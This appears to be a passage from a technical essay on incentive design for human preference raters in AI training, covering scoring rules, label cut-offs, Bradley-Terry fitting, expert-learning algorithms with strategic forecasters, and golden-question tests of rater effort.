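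Every payment table creates cut-offs, even if the company didn't intend them. Each label has two payments, so its expected pay is a straight-line function of the rater's belief. With k labels, the label with the highest expected pay can therefore change at most k − 1 times as the belief rises, and the belief at each change is a cut-off. Small changes to the payments move the cut-offs. Adding 5 cents to both payments for "A slightly better" widens its range to 0.55 to 0.85. Taking 10 cents off both leaves no belief at which the label pays best, because the best choice then changes directly from "about the same" to "A much better" at 0.7.

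The middle label pays $1.40 regardless of the verdict, and the Pittsburgh students who reported 50% to get a guaranteed 75% chance of winning suggest that some raters would choose it for that reason. Replacing the dollars with chances of winning a $2 prize (0, 40, 70, 90 and 100%) deals with risk aversion, but it probably wouldn't stop raters from choosing the middle label for its certainty.

### Which multiple-choice questions have honest answers

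In 2009, Nicolas Lambert and Yoav Shoham worked out which multiple-choice questions people can be paid to answer truthfully. (This is a different Lambert from the one who lectures on RLHF.) In their setting, the respondent picks one answer about an uncertain future event, and her payment depends on that answer and on what happens.

Kahng, Kehne and Procaccia (2020), in *Strategyproof Mean Estimation from Multiple-Choice Questions*, consider a university that asks admitted students whether their chance of enrolling is high, medium or low. For an event with two outcomes, such as enrolling or not, payments can make honest answers optimal if and only if each answer covers an unbroken interval of probabilities, such as 0 to 1/3 for "low".

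This rules out some questions that look reasonable. Suppose a company asks only "Are you confident about which response the panel will prefer?" and wants a yes from raters whose belief is below 0.2 or above 0.8. If "yes" earns at least as much as "no" at beliefs of 0.1 and 0.9, it also earns at least as much at 0.5, because each answer's expected pay at 0.5 is the average of its expected pay at 0.1 and 0.9. A rater at 0.5 would therefore have no financial reason to say no. The company has to ask for direction and confidence together, as the five-level scale does. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) gives the general rule that if an answer is best for two beliefs, it is also best for every mixture of them. Earlier researchers had used this rule to show that no payment based on one outcome can elicit a variance.

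Scoring the answer against more than one outcome relaxes the rule. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) gives an example where two observations make it possible to elicit whether a variance is high, medium or low. Something similar would work for asking whether opinion is divided. If a rater is sure that a share p of the public prefers A, two people drawn at random will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is above 0.32 only when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. The company could pay the rater 68 cents for answering "divided" if the two people disagree, and 32 cents for answering "clear" if they agree.

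With three or more outcomes, Lambert and Shoham's condition is that the answers must divide the possible beliefs into a power diagram, which is stricter than requiring unbroken ranges. In a power diagram, each answer has a weight and a point in the space of beliefs. Each belief belongs to the answer with the smallest value of squared distance to its point minus its weight. On the five-level scale above, the points are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 with equal weights, so the rater picks the label whose midpoint is nearest her probability. The 5-cent bonus for "A slightly better" raised that label's weight. The proof in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* turns any set of points and weights directly into payments.

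Suppose raters can also declare a tie, and the instructions read: "Answer 'tie' if a tie is more likely than not. Otherwise choose the response more likely to win." Each answer covers an unbroken range of beliefs, but no payment scheme gives every rater a reason to answer honestly. A rater who puts the chance of a tie at exactly 50% should expect the same pay for "tie" as for the response she leans toward. Expected pay changes at a constant rate as beliefs shift, so if "tie" and A pay the same for the raters at 50% who lean toward A, they pay the same for all raters at 50%. The same holds for "tie" and B, so A and B must also pay the same at 50%. When the chance of a tie is below 50%, either A and B always pay the same, or one of them always pays more, even for raters who expect the other response to win.

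Asking which of the three verdicts is most likely, and paying $1 for a correct answer, avoids the problem. A rater who puts the chances at 40% tie, 35% A and 25% B then answers "tie", whereas the original instructions called for A. For longer lists of answers, Borgwardt and Frongillo provide a linear program, a routine type of optimisation problem, for checking whether suitable payments exist.

### "Slightly better" without a cut-off

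Most annotation guidelines use words like "slightly better" without giving a probability, and raters earn the same for every label. Two raters who both think a response has a 0.65 probability of being better can then choose different labels, because one thinks "slightly" covers anything up to 0.7 and the other uses it only for near-ties. Neither is lying, since their beliefs don't determine a correct label, and the company can't find out which of them was more careful.

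Stating the cut-offs gives the question a correct answer, and paying by a table like the one above gives the rater a reason to choose it. If the company states the cut-offs but pays a flat fee, it relies on raters' goodwill, which may be enough for many of them. If it pays by the table but doesn't explain it, raters who work out the payments will follow the table's cut-offs and ignore the wording of the labels. A bonus for matching other raters' labels also creates cut-offs, but they depend on how each rater expects the others to use the words.

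Developers who train on graded labels have to assign them numbers afterwards. Afsharrad and colleagues list several ways to do this, including treating four grades of preference as probabilities such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. If a rater means 0.55 by a label that the developer counts as 0.75, the label implies a reward gap of 1.10 instead of 0.20. Afsharrad and colleagues instead estimate cut-offs from the data, which avoids arbitrary numbers. These cut-offs are the same for every rater and describe how raters used the labels as a group.

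### Why Bradley–Terry needs inconsistent votes

Bradley–Terry fitting estimates the reward gap between responses A and B from the share of votes for A. This works only if votes on the same pair vary, and vary more when the responses are closer in quality.

A rater who earns $1 for matching the panel has no reason to vary her vote. If she believes the panel will choose A with probability 0.60 and judges the same pair a hundred times without changing her mind, she votes for A every time. The Bradley–Terry loss then keeps falling as the score gap between A and B grows, so no finite gap fits best. The same happens if her probability is 0.51 or 0.99. To produce the model's predicted frequencies at 0.60, she would have to vote for A at random 60% of the time. Her chance of matching the panel would then be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so she would earn an average of 8 cents less per vote than by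 always choosing A.

Better incentives can therefore make votes less informative about strength. A careless rater who sometimes clicks the wrong button produces a moderate gap, and a careful one produces an enormous gap, even if both believe the probability is 0.60. Bonuses for golden questions have a similar effect, because a rater who doesn't know which questions are golden does best by always giving the answer she thinks is more likely.

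Paid cut-offs avoid the conflict because each answer shows how strong the rater's preference is. If a rater paid by the five-level table chooses "A slightly better", her probability is between 0.6 and 0.8, which corresponds to a reward gap between 0.405 and 1.386. The developer can train on the midpoint, 0.7, without making her contradict herself.

### What pooled votes measure

Votes can vary across raters even when each rater votes consistently. Whether the raters' average belief can be recovered from their votes depends on how their beliefs are spread. In each group below, the mean belief that the panel prefers A is 0.60.

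| Beliefs in the group | Share voting for A | Fitted Bradley–Terry gap |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone believes 0.60 | 100% | no finite value |
| 60% believe 0.90, 40% believe 0.15 | 60% | 0.405 |
| One third believe 0.90, two thirds believe 0.45 | 33% | −0.693 |

The last row shows the three-rater panel on a larger scale. The vote share matches the mean belief only in the middle row, and that match is a coincidence. In general, pooled votes measure the share of raters whose belief is above the cut-off.

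Under some conditions, that share does measure the distance between two responses. In the model Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, each response has a true quality, which each rater perceives with some random error. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses this model and a broader family of the same kind to study raters who know more than the ranking they report. A rater's ranking follows directly from what she perceived, so the randomness comes from differences in perception. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the share choosing A is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability.

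The fitted gap is again a ratio of the difference in quality to noise, so it depends on who votes. Suppose 60% of ordinary raters choose A. If the company replaces them with raters whose errors are half as large, the gap doubles to 0.81 and A's share rises to 69%, even though the responses are the same. A developer who merges votes from expert and casual raters would therefore get different gaps for pairs with the same difference in quality, depending on who judged them.

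Pooling also requires raters' errors to be independent. If the same confident tone misleads every rater, their votes agree and the fitted gap is large, even if the real difference is small or favours the other response. Shared knowledge has a similar effect on paid votes. In the example of the weaker model, every rater had good reason to vote for B even when her own reading favoured A, so adding raters could not recover those readings.

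Graded labels reduce this loss but don't eliminate it. If everyone in a group puts the probability at 0.61, they all choose "A slightly better", and the midpoint of that label's interval, 0.70, overstates their belief by 0.09 however many people answer. Kahng and colleagues show that when everyone uses the same k equal intervals, the estimated mean can be wrong by as much as 1/(2k), which is 0.10 for five labels and 0.25 for two. The error shrinks as the group grows only if the cut-offs vary from person to person.

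In practice, most of the pooling happens across prompts, inside the reward model. Suppose raters usually favour answers with citations but reject them when a citation is false. If a reward model can't detect false citations, answers that look alike to it win some comparisons and lose others, so it fits a moderate gap between the scores. A model that could detect them would predict the votes more reliably and fit larger gaps to the same data. Here the gap partly reflects how well the model can predict raters' votes, which has no fixed relation to how strongly any rater felt. Afsharrad and colleagues prove a related result for graded labels. If a model can place every training example in its correct category, the training loss alone no longer keeps the scores finite, so they add a penalty on large values.

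## Expert-learning algorithms and what votes do to them

So far, every rater's vote has counted the same. A company that employs the same raters for months could do better by tracking how often each one is right and giving more weight to those with good records. An expert-learning algorithm does this by combining several advisers' forecasts and reweighting the advisers by their record. Computer scientists have studied these algorithms since the 1990s and can prove limits on how badly they can do in the worst case.

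The proofs usually assume that the advisers have no interests of their own. Roughgarden and Schrijvers asked what happens when they do. Their example is FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined election polls and also published ratings of the pollsters. A pollster with a low rating can lose business, so pollsters have a reason to report whatever protects their ratings.

### Forecasts, outcomes and regret

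The standard procedure repeats four steps for each event:

1. Each expert reports a probability that the event will happen.
2. The algorithm makes its own forecast, counting each expert in proportion to her weight.
3. The event happens or it doesn't.
4. The algorithm and the experts each take a loss, and the algorithm cuts the weights of experts with large losses.

The classic version of the algorithm multiplies each expert's weight by 1 − η × loss, where the learning rate, η, is a small number that sets how fast the weights change. With η = 0.1, an expert with a loss of 0.36 keeps 96.4% of her weight, and one with no loss keeps all of it.

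An algorithm can guarantee a loss close to that of the best expert, but not a small loss, because all the experts may be bad. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the single expert who did best over all the events. If the algorithm loses 230 over 1,000 events and the best expert loses 180, the regret is 50, or 0.05 per event. Researchers say an algorithm has no regret, or vanishing regret, if its regret per event shrinks towards zero as events accumulate. Good algorithms achieve this for any sequence of events, including one that an opponent chooses to make them do badly.

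An algorithm that must name an outcome, without hedging, can't guarantee vanishing regret. Suppose one expert always says yes, another always says no, and events always go against the algorithm's choice. After 1,000 events the algorithm has a loss of 1,000, while one of the experts has a loss of 500 or less. The best such an algorithm can guarantee is therefore about twice the best expert's loss. An algorithm that chooses at random, in proportion to the weights, avoids the factor of 2 and can have vanishing regret.

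### Experts who want influence

Roughgarden and Schrijvers assume that each expert wants the highest expected weight after the next event. The update multiplies her current weight by a number that depends on her report, so she wants the highest expected multiplier. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that an update makes honest reports optimal if and only if the multiplier is a proper scoring rule. The result also covers experts who collude to raise their total weight, since their expected total is highest when each member's expected weight is highest. The multiplier has to stay positive, which rules out the logarithmic rule unless the company keeps reports away from 0 and 1.

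With quadratic loss, the classic update already meets the condition. Experts report honestly, and the usual guarantees apply to what they really believe.

The trouble starts with absolute loss, which FiveThirtyEight used in rating pollsters. It is also the natural measure for a company that picks response A with probability q, because the loss is then the chance of picking the wrong response. An expert who believes p and reports q expects the classic update to multiply her weight by

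1 − η × [p + (1 − 2p) × q]

Expected absolute loss is linear in the report q, which pushes experts to report 0 or 1. Suppose one expert gives an event a probability of 0.49 and another is certain it will happen. Their average belief is 0.745, which clearly favours the event, but the algorithm receives a 0 and a 1 and has to break a tie.

Standard regret proofs compare the algorithm's loss with the loss of the best expert's reports, and they hold even if the experts lie. A company wants to know how it did against the best expert's beliefs, since it could have had those forecasts if she had been honest. The two comparisons are the same only when experts report honestly.

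Roughgarden and Schrijvers show how much an expert's loss by her reports can differ from her loss by her beliefs. Suppose the two experts always disagree, events always go against the algorithm, and each expert is certain when right and nearly undecided when wrong. Over 1,000 events the algorithm loses 1,000. One of the experts loses at most 500 by her reports and about 250 by her beliefs, because each of her errors came from a belief close to one half. The algorithm's loss is therefore about 4 times her loss by her beliefs.

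### What honesty costs under absolute loss

The obvious repair is to keep measuring the algorithm by absolute loss but update the weights with a proper rule. For algorithms that must name an outcome, Roughgarden and Schrijvers use the spherical rule, which divides the probability the expert gave to the actual outcome by √(q² + (1 − q)²). An expert who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a score of 0.72 if she reports 0.6 and 0.60 if she reports 1. For algorithms that may randomise, they use the quadratic rule and round the combined forecast to 0 or 1 when it is within 0.382 of either. The rounding is needed because quadratic loss can be much smaller than absolute loss. If everyone says 0.9 and the event happens, the algorithm's absolute loss is 0.1 but the quadratic loss used in the update is only 0.01, so without rounding the algorithm could keep taking small losses while its weights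 changed little.

| Algorithm | Experts | Worst long-run loss, as a multiple of the best expert's true loss |
|---|---|---|
| Names an outcome, classic update | honest by assumption | 2 |
| Names an outcome, classic update | want weight, so report 0 or 1 | 4 |
| Names an outcome, spherical update | want weight, so report honestly | at most 2 + √2, about 3.41 |
| Randomises, classic update | honest by assumption | 1 |
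| Randomises, quadratic update with rounding | want weight, so report honestly | at most 2.62 |

When experts are selfish, the honest rules beat the classic update, but neither matches the performance possible with honest experts. Part of the gap is unavoidable. An expert who always says 0.5 and one who always claims certainty but is right every other time both have an average absolute loss of 0.5. A strictly proper rule must leave the first expert with more weight, because otherwise someone who believes 0.5 would have no reason to report it. An opponent can wait until the cautious expert's weight has grown and then make her confidently wrong, and the algorithm will follow her. With the spherical rule, this forces the algorithm's loss to be at least 2.2 times the best expert's.

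Roughgarden and Schrijvers conclude that algorithms that multiply weights as described can't achieve vanishing regret for absolute loss when experts want to gain weight. If the update doesn't reward honesty, the theorem also requires that the experts' best report either changes smoothly with their belief or, at some point, fails to rise as their belief rises. Ordinary updates meet this condition.

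The worst case requires an opponent, and the algorithms may do much better on ordinary data. In a simulation, ten experts drifted between periods of being well informed and periods of being misled. After 200,000 events, the honest rules had lost about 1.003 times as much as the best expert, while the classic update with selfish experts had lost 1.14 times as much. The choice of honest rule made little difference.

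### The weighted-score update

Freeman and colleagues object that an expert should want a larger share of the total weight rather than a larger raw weight, since doubling everyone's weight would give no one more influence. An expert's share is also the probability that a randomising algorithm follows her.

When experts care about their share of the total weight, the classic update doesn't make honest reporting optimal, even with quadratic loss. Suppose there are three experts, η is 0.2, and two of them report 0. The third believes 0.5. If the event happens, the other two lose a fifth of their weight, so the total shrinks and each unit of her own weight becomes a larger share. She therefore cares a little more about scoring well in that case, and her best report is about 0.52. The misreport is small, but to find it she has to guess what the others will report, which a system designed for honest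 reporting shouldn't require.

The remedy comes from betting. Freeman and colleagues treat the shares as money. At each event, every expert stakes a fraction η of her share on her own accuracy, and those who did worse than average pay those who did better. The total stays at 1, so the algorithm never has to rescale. This is the weighted-score update:

new share = old share × [1 − η × (her loss − average loss)]

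The average weights each expert's loss by her current share. Suppose the three raters who put the probability that an expert panel prefers A at 0.90, 0.45 and 0.45 start with equal shares. If the panel prefers A, their quadratic losses are 0.01, 0.3025 and 0.3025, which average 0.205. With η = 0.2, the first rater's share rises from 0.333 to 0.346 and the other two shares each fall to 0.327. If the panel prefers B, the first rater's share falls to 0.306 and the other two each rise to 0.347.

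The rater's own loss appears in the formula twice, once directly and once inside the average, and the net effect is to subtract η × share × (1 − share) × her loss. The rest depends on other people's reports, which she can't change, so her expected share is a constant minus a fixed multiple of her expected loss. Under a proper loss, the honest report minimises her expected loss and so maximises her expected share. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) shows that, in general, it is enough for an expert's chance of selection to fall linearly as her loss rises, provided the loss is bounded. The classic update fails because dividing by the total makes this relationship nonlinear.

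The same formula limits the regret. With K experts, the best one starts with a share of 1/K. Each time she beats the average, her share grows by a factor of about 1 + η × her lead. A share can't exceed 1, so her accumulated lead over the average can't be large, and that lead is the algorithm's regret. Freeman and colleagues show that it is at most ln(K)/η + ηT after T events. Setting η to √(ln K / T) balances the two terms and gives

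regret ≤ 2√(T ln K)

With ten raters, the limit is 304 for 10,000 pairs, or 0.030 per pair, and it falls to 0.003 per pair for a million pairs. The limit also holds if the algorithm uses the weighted average of the forecasts instead of picking one expert, provided the loss is convex, as quadratic loss is.

Freeman and colleagues tested the update on forecasts of American football games from a FiveThirtyEight contest. In the 2018–2019 season, 302 people predicted all 267 games, and the researchers ran the algorithms on random groups of them. Given the same reports, the weighted-score update had almost the same regret as the classic update. Hedge, a standard algorithm that has stronger guarantees for quadratic loss but doesn't guarantee honesty, did better than both. The test can't show whether the update makes people more honest, because the forecasters were responding to the contest's incentives,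 not the update's.

The update gives a rater only a weak incentive to report honestly on any single pair. With ten raters, equal shares and η set for 10,000 pairs, a rater who reports 0.7 when she believes 0.6 loses about a thousandth of one percentage point of influence. But if she misreports by 0.1 on every pair, and the raters are otherwise equally good, she ends with roughly a quarter of the influence she would have had by reporting honestly.

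A company may also be able to afford only one rater per pair, in which case it learns only that rater's loss. Freeman and colleagues have an algorithm that keeps reports honest in this case, but for ten raters and 10,000 pairs its regret limit is about 6,700, which is close to no guarantee. One of Zimmert and Marinov's algorithms also keeps reports honest and lowers the limit to about 2,800. Sadeghi and Fazel (2023), in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, consider the case where the company picks several experts at a time. Treating every possible group as one expert preserves honesty, but 100 raters form 161,700 groups of three, so they design methods that need less computation. One adds random noise to each expert's total loss and picks the experts with the lowest totals. Reports are approximately honest if the noise comes from a Laplace distribution, but not if it comes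 from the more familiar Gaussian distribution.

### Experts who plan ahead

These experts look only one event ahead. Someone who wants influence for the next year, or a prize at the end, might accept a loss now to gain later. Freeman and colleagues found that such people can gain by lying under the weighted-score update, although the gain was negligible in their examples.

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) gave the first guarantee of vanishing regret with far-sighted experts, though it ensures only approximate honesty. As Sadeghi and Fazel summarise the result, a version of Hedge makes it a losing strategy for experts to report anything further from their beliefs than a distance on the order of 1/√T, where T is the number of events. For 10,000 events, that distance is on the order of 0.01, much smaller than the errors people make anyway.

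*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) introduced an algorithm that makes exactly honest reporting optimal for experts. For each past event, the algorithm draws one expert at random and gives her a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ × her loss on that event. It then follows the expert with the fewest points, and repeats all the draws before the next event. A better forecast can only reduce an expert's chance of a point, whichever future event she wants to influence.

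Only one expert can receive a point for each event, so the algorithm discards most of the information it receives. Its regret grows like √(TN) × log T, where N is the number of experts, whereas with honest experts it could grow like √(T ln N). With 1,000 experts, √(TN) is about 12 times √(T ln N). Komiyama and colleagues suspect that some extra regret is unavoidable but haven't proved it. They also assume that each expert treats the events as unrelated, so that nothing she sees in one changes what she expects in the next. This assumption is doubtful for preference data, because a rater who has watched a panel reject ten long answers in a row will expect it to reject the next one.

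### What survives when raters only vote

Now suppose the company accepts only votes. It treats a vote for A as a forecast of 1 and a vote for B as a forecast of 0. An expert panel still judges each pair afterwards, which is a generous assumption because most preference data has no such verdict.

A voter's loss is 0 if she is right and 1 if she is wrong, under both quadratic and absolute loss. The weighted-score update therefore works like the $1 payment for matching the panel. She does best to vote honestly for the response she thinks is more likely to win, though her vote doesn't show how likely she thinks that is.

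The limit of 2√(T ln K) on regret against the best rater also holds for votes, because it holds for any sequence of reports between 0 and 1. With ten raters (K) and 10,000 pairs (T), the algorithm's total loss is at most 304 higher than that of the rater whose votes were right most often.

### What votes forfeit

When raters vote, the regret guarantee of expert-learning algorithms no longer holds against the best rater's beliefs. If a rater accurately assigns probability p to the likelier response, voting for it instead of reporting p adds (1 − p)² to her expected quadratic loss.

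| Belief in the likelier response | Expected loss, stating it | Expected loss, voting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

If all ten raters share a belief of 0.6 on every pair, they vote unanimously, and the algorithm forecasts certainty. Its expected loss over 10,000 pairs is 4,000, compared with 2,400 for any one rater's stated beliefs. Over 20,000 pairs, the limit on regret against the best voter rises only from 304 to 429. The gap in expected loss between the algorithm and the stated beliefs doubles from 1,600 to 3,200, so more data does not close it. The regret guarantee still holds because the best voter has the same expected loss as the algorithm.

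A developer can avoid the part of this damage that comes from reading a vote as certainty. She could enter each rater as five advisers, who forecast 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 for whichever response the rater chose. The weights would move to the adviser at 0.6, and the algorithm would soon lose about 0.24 per pair. The regret limit would rise from 304 to 396, because there would be fifty advisers instead of ten. An honest vote would still be the rater's best choice, because all of her advisers favor the response she voted for.

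That repair works when a rater is equally sure every time. Consider two raters whose votes are each right 75% of the time. One is 75% sure of every vote. The other is certain and correct on half the pairs and has no idea on the rest. For both, the best fixed probability to assign to a vote is 0.75, which gives an average loss of 0.1875 per pair. If they could state probabilities, the first would still lose 0.1875, but the second would lose only 0.125. An algorithm that receives only their votes gives them equal influence, even though the second is more useful. If her guesses on the pairs she is unsure about turn out slightly worse than chance, the algorithm shifts influence to the first.

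A vote doesn't show how much a rater's confidence varies from pair to pair. If her probabilities are accurate, the loss that remains after reading every vote as the best fixed probability is the variance of her belief in the response she votes for. Since that belief lies between 0.5 and 1, the variance is at most 0.0625, the value the second rater reaches. No algorithm given only her votes can do better, and the total loss grows in proportion to the number of pairs. Other information might reduce this loss. The text of the responses may show which pairs are hard, and so may disagreement among other raters if they don't all know the same things.

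Roughgarden and Schrijvers give a worst-case lower bound under absolute loss that applies directly to votes. If two different beliefs lead to the same report, an algorithm that must name an outcome can lose at least (2 + d) times the best expert's true loss, where d is the distance between the beliefs. Beliefs of 0.51 and 1 both lead to a vote for A, so the factor is at least 2.49. Randomising can at most halve it, to about 1.25, so regret cannot vanish. Under absolute loss, this is true even when raters can state probabilities. Under quadratic loss, regret can vanish if raters report probabilities but not if they vote.

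Finer labels reduce the loss but don't eliminate it. On the five-level scale described earlier, an honest rater's belief is at most 0.1 from the midpoint of her label. An algorithm that treats each label as its midpoint therefore loses at most 0.01 more per pair than it would with her stated probabilities. With votes, the extra loss can reach 0.0625 per pair, even if the algorithm converts each vote to the best fixed probability.

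## What a preference report can be scored against

The guarantees for scoring rules and expert-learning algorithms relied on a later verdict from an expert panel, which preference data rarely includes. A scoring rule therefore can't be applied until the developer chooses a reference event, and that choice also determines what the rater's probability means.

### One rater, five honest reports

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, ask which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. Imagine that response A says "Maine" and nothing else, while response B says "Florida" and adds a friendly paragraph about the Atlantic. A rater who knows the answer prefers A, but she expects 70% of other raters to choose B. Her honest report for A depends on the reference event:

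| Reference event | Her honest report for A | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| A map shows that A's answer is correct | 0.98 | Everything about the responses except accuracy |
| An expert panel prefers A | 0.90 | Her own opinion, wherever she disagrees with the panel |
| A randomly drawn rater votes for A | 0.30 | Her knowledge of the answer |
| She chooses A again next month | 0.95 | Any check on whether she is right |
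| The company's answer key says A | 0.85 | Any incentive on pairs that have no known answer |

All five reports are honest. A developer who mixed them in one dataset would be averaging answers to five different questions.

### Forecasting other raters' votes

Another rater's vote is the easiest reference event to get, because it exists for any pair that two people judge. If the company scores the Maine expert against such a vote with the quadratic rule, reporting her own preference of 0.95 would add 0.65², or 0.42, to her expected loss, so she reports 0.30. A reward model that treated 0.30 as her preference would put B ahead by 0.85, although she would choose A.

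Her forecast is still useful to a developer who wants to know what the public would choose. If the true share for A is 30%, the share among 25 voters is typically off by about 9 percentage points, so one rater whose forecasts are typically off by 9 points is as accurate on that pair as 25 voters. But forecasters can share a mistake. If 60% of raters privately prefer A and each of them believes that 70% of the others would choose B, the forecasts for A average 30%, while 60% of the votes go to A.

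The company can keep the reference votes honest by paying the people who cast them a flat fee, since raters paid for agreement can gain by voting strategically. But it can't recover the expert's knowledge from her forecast, because she reports 0.30 for Maine, and so does someone who believes the answer is Florida and thinks 70% of people agree. To learn her own choice, the company has to ask for a vote as well as a forecast.

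A rater who forecasts other raters also has reason to judge by whatever they judge by. Kong and Schoenebeck illustrate this with essay grading. A grader who reads for quality judges it correctly 70% of the time, one who checks only the writing style judges that correctly 90% of the time, and anyone can see how long the essay is. Good style usually goes with good quality, but length is unrelated to it. If the other graders check only the style, a grader who does the same can forecast their verdicts with an expected quadratic loss of 0.15, compared with 0.24 if she reads for quality. If the others go by length, she can forecast their verdicts perfectly without reading the essay. A rater of chatbot answers who thinks that other raters favour the longer response has the same reason to skip the reading.

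### Expert verdicts and checkable facts

An expert is more likely to look past length and style, but experts are expensive. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, estimate how many of a rater's labels an expert would have to check to find out whether she is careful. If η is her commitment level in the coin-flip model described earlier, careful raters choose A with probability p and the expert chooses A with probability s, then

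chance that rater and expert agree = ½ + ½ × η × c, where c = 4 × (p − ½) × (s − ½)

When p and s are both 0.95, c is 0.81, so a fully committed rater agrees with the expert about 90% of the time, while a rater who flips a coin agrees 50% of the time. When both are 0.70, c is 0.16 and the fully committed rater agrees 58% of the time, so the expert needs many labels to tell the two raters apart. On three of the four preference datasets that the researchers examined, it took between 100 and 500 labels per rater to bring the error down to a reasonable level. These figures are optimistic, because the calculation assumes the test can use the population's true preferences, which no company knows. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert would have to check several hundred of them. Liu, Wang and colleagues observe that the company could then hire the experts to do the labelling, but would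 have to find a way to assess the experts.

Giving a rater a reason to be honest takes fewer expert verdicts than measuring how careful she is. A company that pays 50 cents × (1 − loss) on every pair could instead pay $25 × (1 − loss) on one pair in 50, chosen at random after she has reported. Her expected pay for any report stays the same, so honesty remains her best strategy on all 50 pairs. Her pay varies much more, however, which matters if she dislikes risk. Scoring against expert verdicts also means that she has to predict what the experts will say, so if she thinks they overvalue caution, the data won't record her disagreement.

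A checkable fact, such as a treaty's date, doesn't depend on anyone's taste, and an honest probability states how sure the rater is of it. The company can check code in a similar way by running it. But most differences between responses concern tone, length, emphasis or usefulness, and a response with the right date can still be the worse one. Some facts also take a long time to establish. *Replication Markets* (2020), a paper on forecasting whether published studies will replicate, notes that researchers can attempt to replicate only a small fraction of studies and that the results take a year to arrive.

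### The rater's own later choice

Showing a rater the same pair twice takes other people out of the question. *How Humans Help LLMs* recommends this as a check on effort. A coin-flipper repeats her vote half the time. A careful rater may change her mind too, and the model uses δ for the probability that she has no settled view and guesses:

chance of the same vote twice = ½ + ½ × η × (1 − δ)

When δ is 0.1, a rater with a commitment level of 0.9 repeats about 90% of her votes, and one at 0.5 repeats about 72%. These rates don't depend on how divided the public is. The company therefore learns more from a repeated pair than from an expert's label whenever 1 − δ is larger than the average value of c, which is likely if most pairs are close.

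The formula can't distinguish carelessness from changeable preferences. The 68.0% repeat rate in the study of chatbot memory gives η × (1 − δ) = 0.36, which could mean that participants were fully attentive with very changeable preferences, or inattentive with firm ones. The check also misses consistent lazy habits, since a rater who always picks the longer response repeats 100% of her votes.

The company could turn the repeat into a reference event by asking, "How likely are you to choose A if you see this pair again next month?" An honest answer describes how stable her preference is, and it is the only one of the five reports in the table that concerns her own taste. But she also controls the outcome, so if she remembers the pair, she can report 1, choose A again and earn a perfect score. To prevent this, the company would have to hide the repeats among hundreds of other pairs and wait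 long enough for her to forget them.

### How golden questions work

Liu, Cai and colleagues analyse the bonus for golden questions, the hidden comparisons with known answers, under two models of effort. The first is the coin-flip model, with θ as the commitment level. In the second, low effort shrinks every reward gap:

P(rater chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θd))

Here d is the Bradley–Terry gap between the responses. When d = 2.2, a fully committed rater (θ = 1) chooses A 90% of the time, and one with θ = 0.5 chooses it 75% of the time.

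The company can't see θ, so it uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the rater's answers to the golden questions most probable. She receives the bonus if the estimate passes a threshold. In the coin-flip model, if a careful person would never get a golden question wrong, a rater gets a share (1 + θ)/2 of them right on average. If she answers 45 of 50 correctly, the estimate is 0.8.

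A longer test only slowly reduces the risk that a rater who complies will fail. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that this risk shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions, so going from 25 questions to 100 cuts it by a factor of about 2.4. The risk would fall exponentially if, for example, the rater's commitment stayed at 0.95 and the threshold were 0.8. But a rater who understands the test can respond to its accuracy by relaxing until she is only just above the threshold. To get the commitment it wants, the company has to set the threshold close to that level, which leaves even a rater who complies with some risk of failing. This raises the company's costs, because risk-averse raters want higher pay to accept the risk.

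The company can also pay raters for each correct golden answer instead of setting a pass mark. Its loss from being unable to observe effort then shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of golden questions, so 100 questions leave a quarter of the loss that 25 do. Liu, Cai and colleagues still see an advantage in the pass mark because it gives the company clearer control over how much effort raters choose.

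Their theory requires that a golden question have a nearly certain answer and look like the other questions, so that raters can't save their effort for it. To find candidates, they choose the pairs for which an existing reward model's predicted probability is furthest from one half. On most of the six datasets they tested, the most certain 10% of the model's predictions matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time. They suggest having human experts filter the candidates, then using between a few tens and a hundred of them, because raters can defeat a small set, for instance by colluding.

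### What the golden-question experiment found

Liu, Cai and colleagues recruited 90 people on Prolific, a site for paid online studies. Each participant chose the safer response in nine pairs. Two of the nine were golden questions, and participants who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 participants, the golden questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which response to select, a common attention check in surveys. The researchers measured accuracy on the remaining seven pairs, which also had fairly clear answers.

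| Type of golden question | Accuracy of those who got both right | Accuracy of those who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The hidden questions separated careful raters from careless ones somewhat better, but the evidence is thin. One wrong answer out of seven lowers a score by 14 points, so both gaps amount to less than one answer per person, and with 45 people in each group, the difference between the gaps could be chance. Because everyone could earn the bonus, the experiment can't show whether it made anyone more careful.

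Two golden questions also make a weak test, because someone who clicks at random gets both right a quarter of the time. Whether the test catches half-hearted raters depends on which model of effort is correct. The reward model gave the right answer to each golden question a probability above 0.9999, a reward gap of at least 9.2. In the coin-flip model, a rater with θ = 0.5 gets both right 56% of the time. In the shrinking-gap model, she still gets each one right 99% of the time and nearly always receives the bonus, although her accuracy on an ordinary pair drops from 90% to 75%. If the shrinking-gap model is closer to the truth, companies should prefer golden questions that are clear but take some work.

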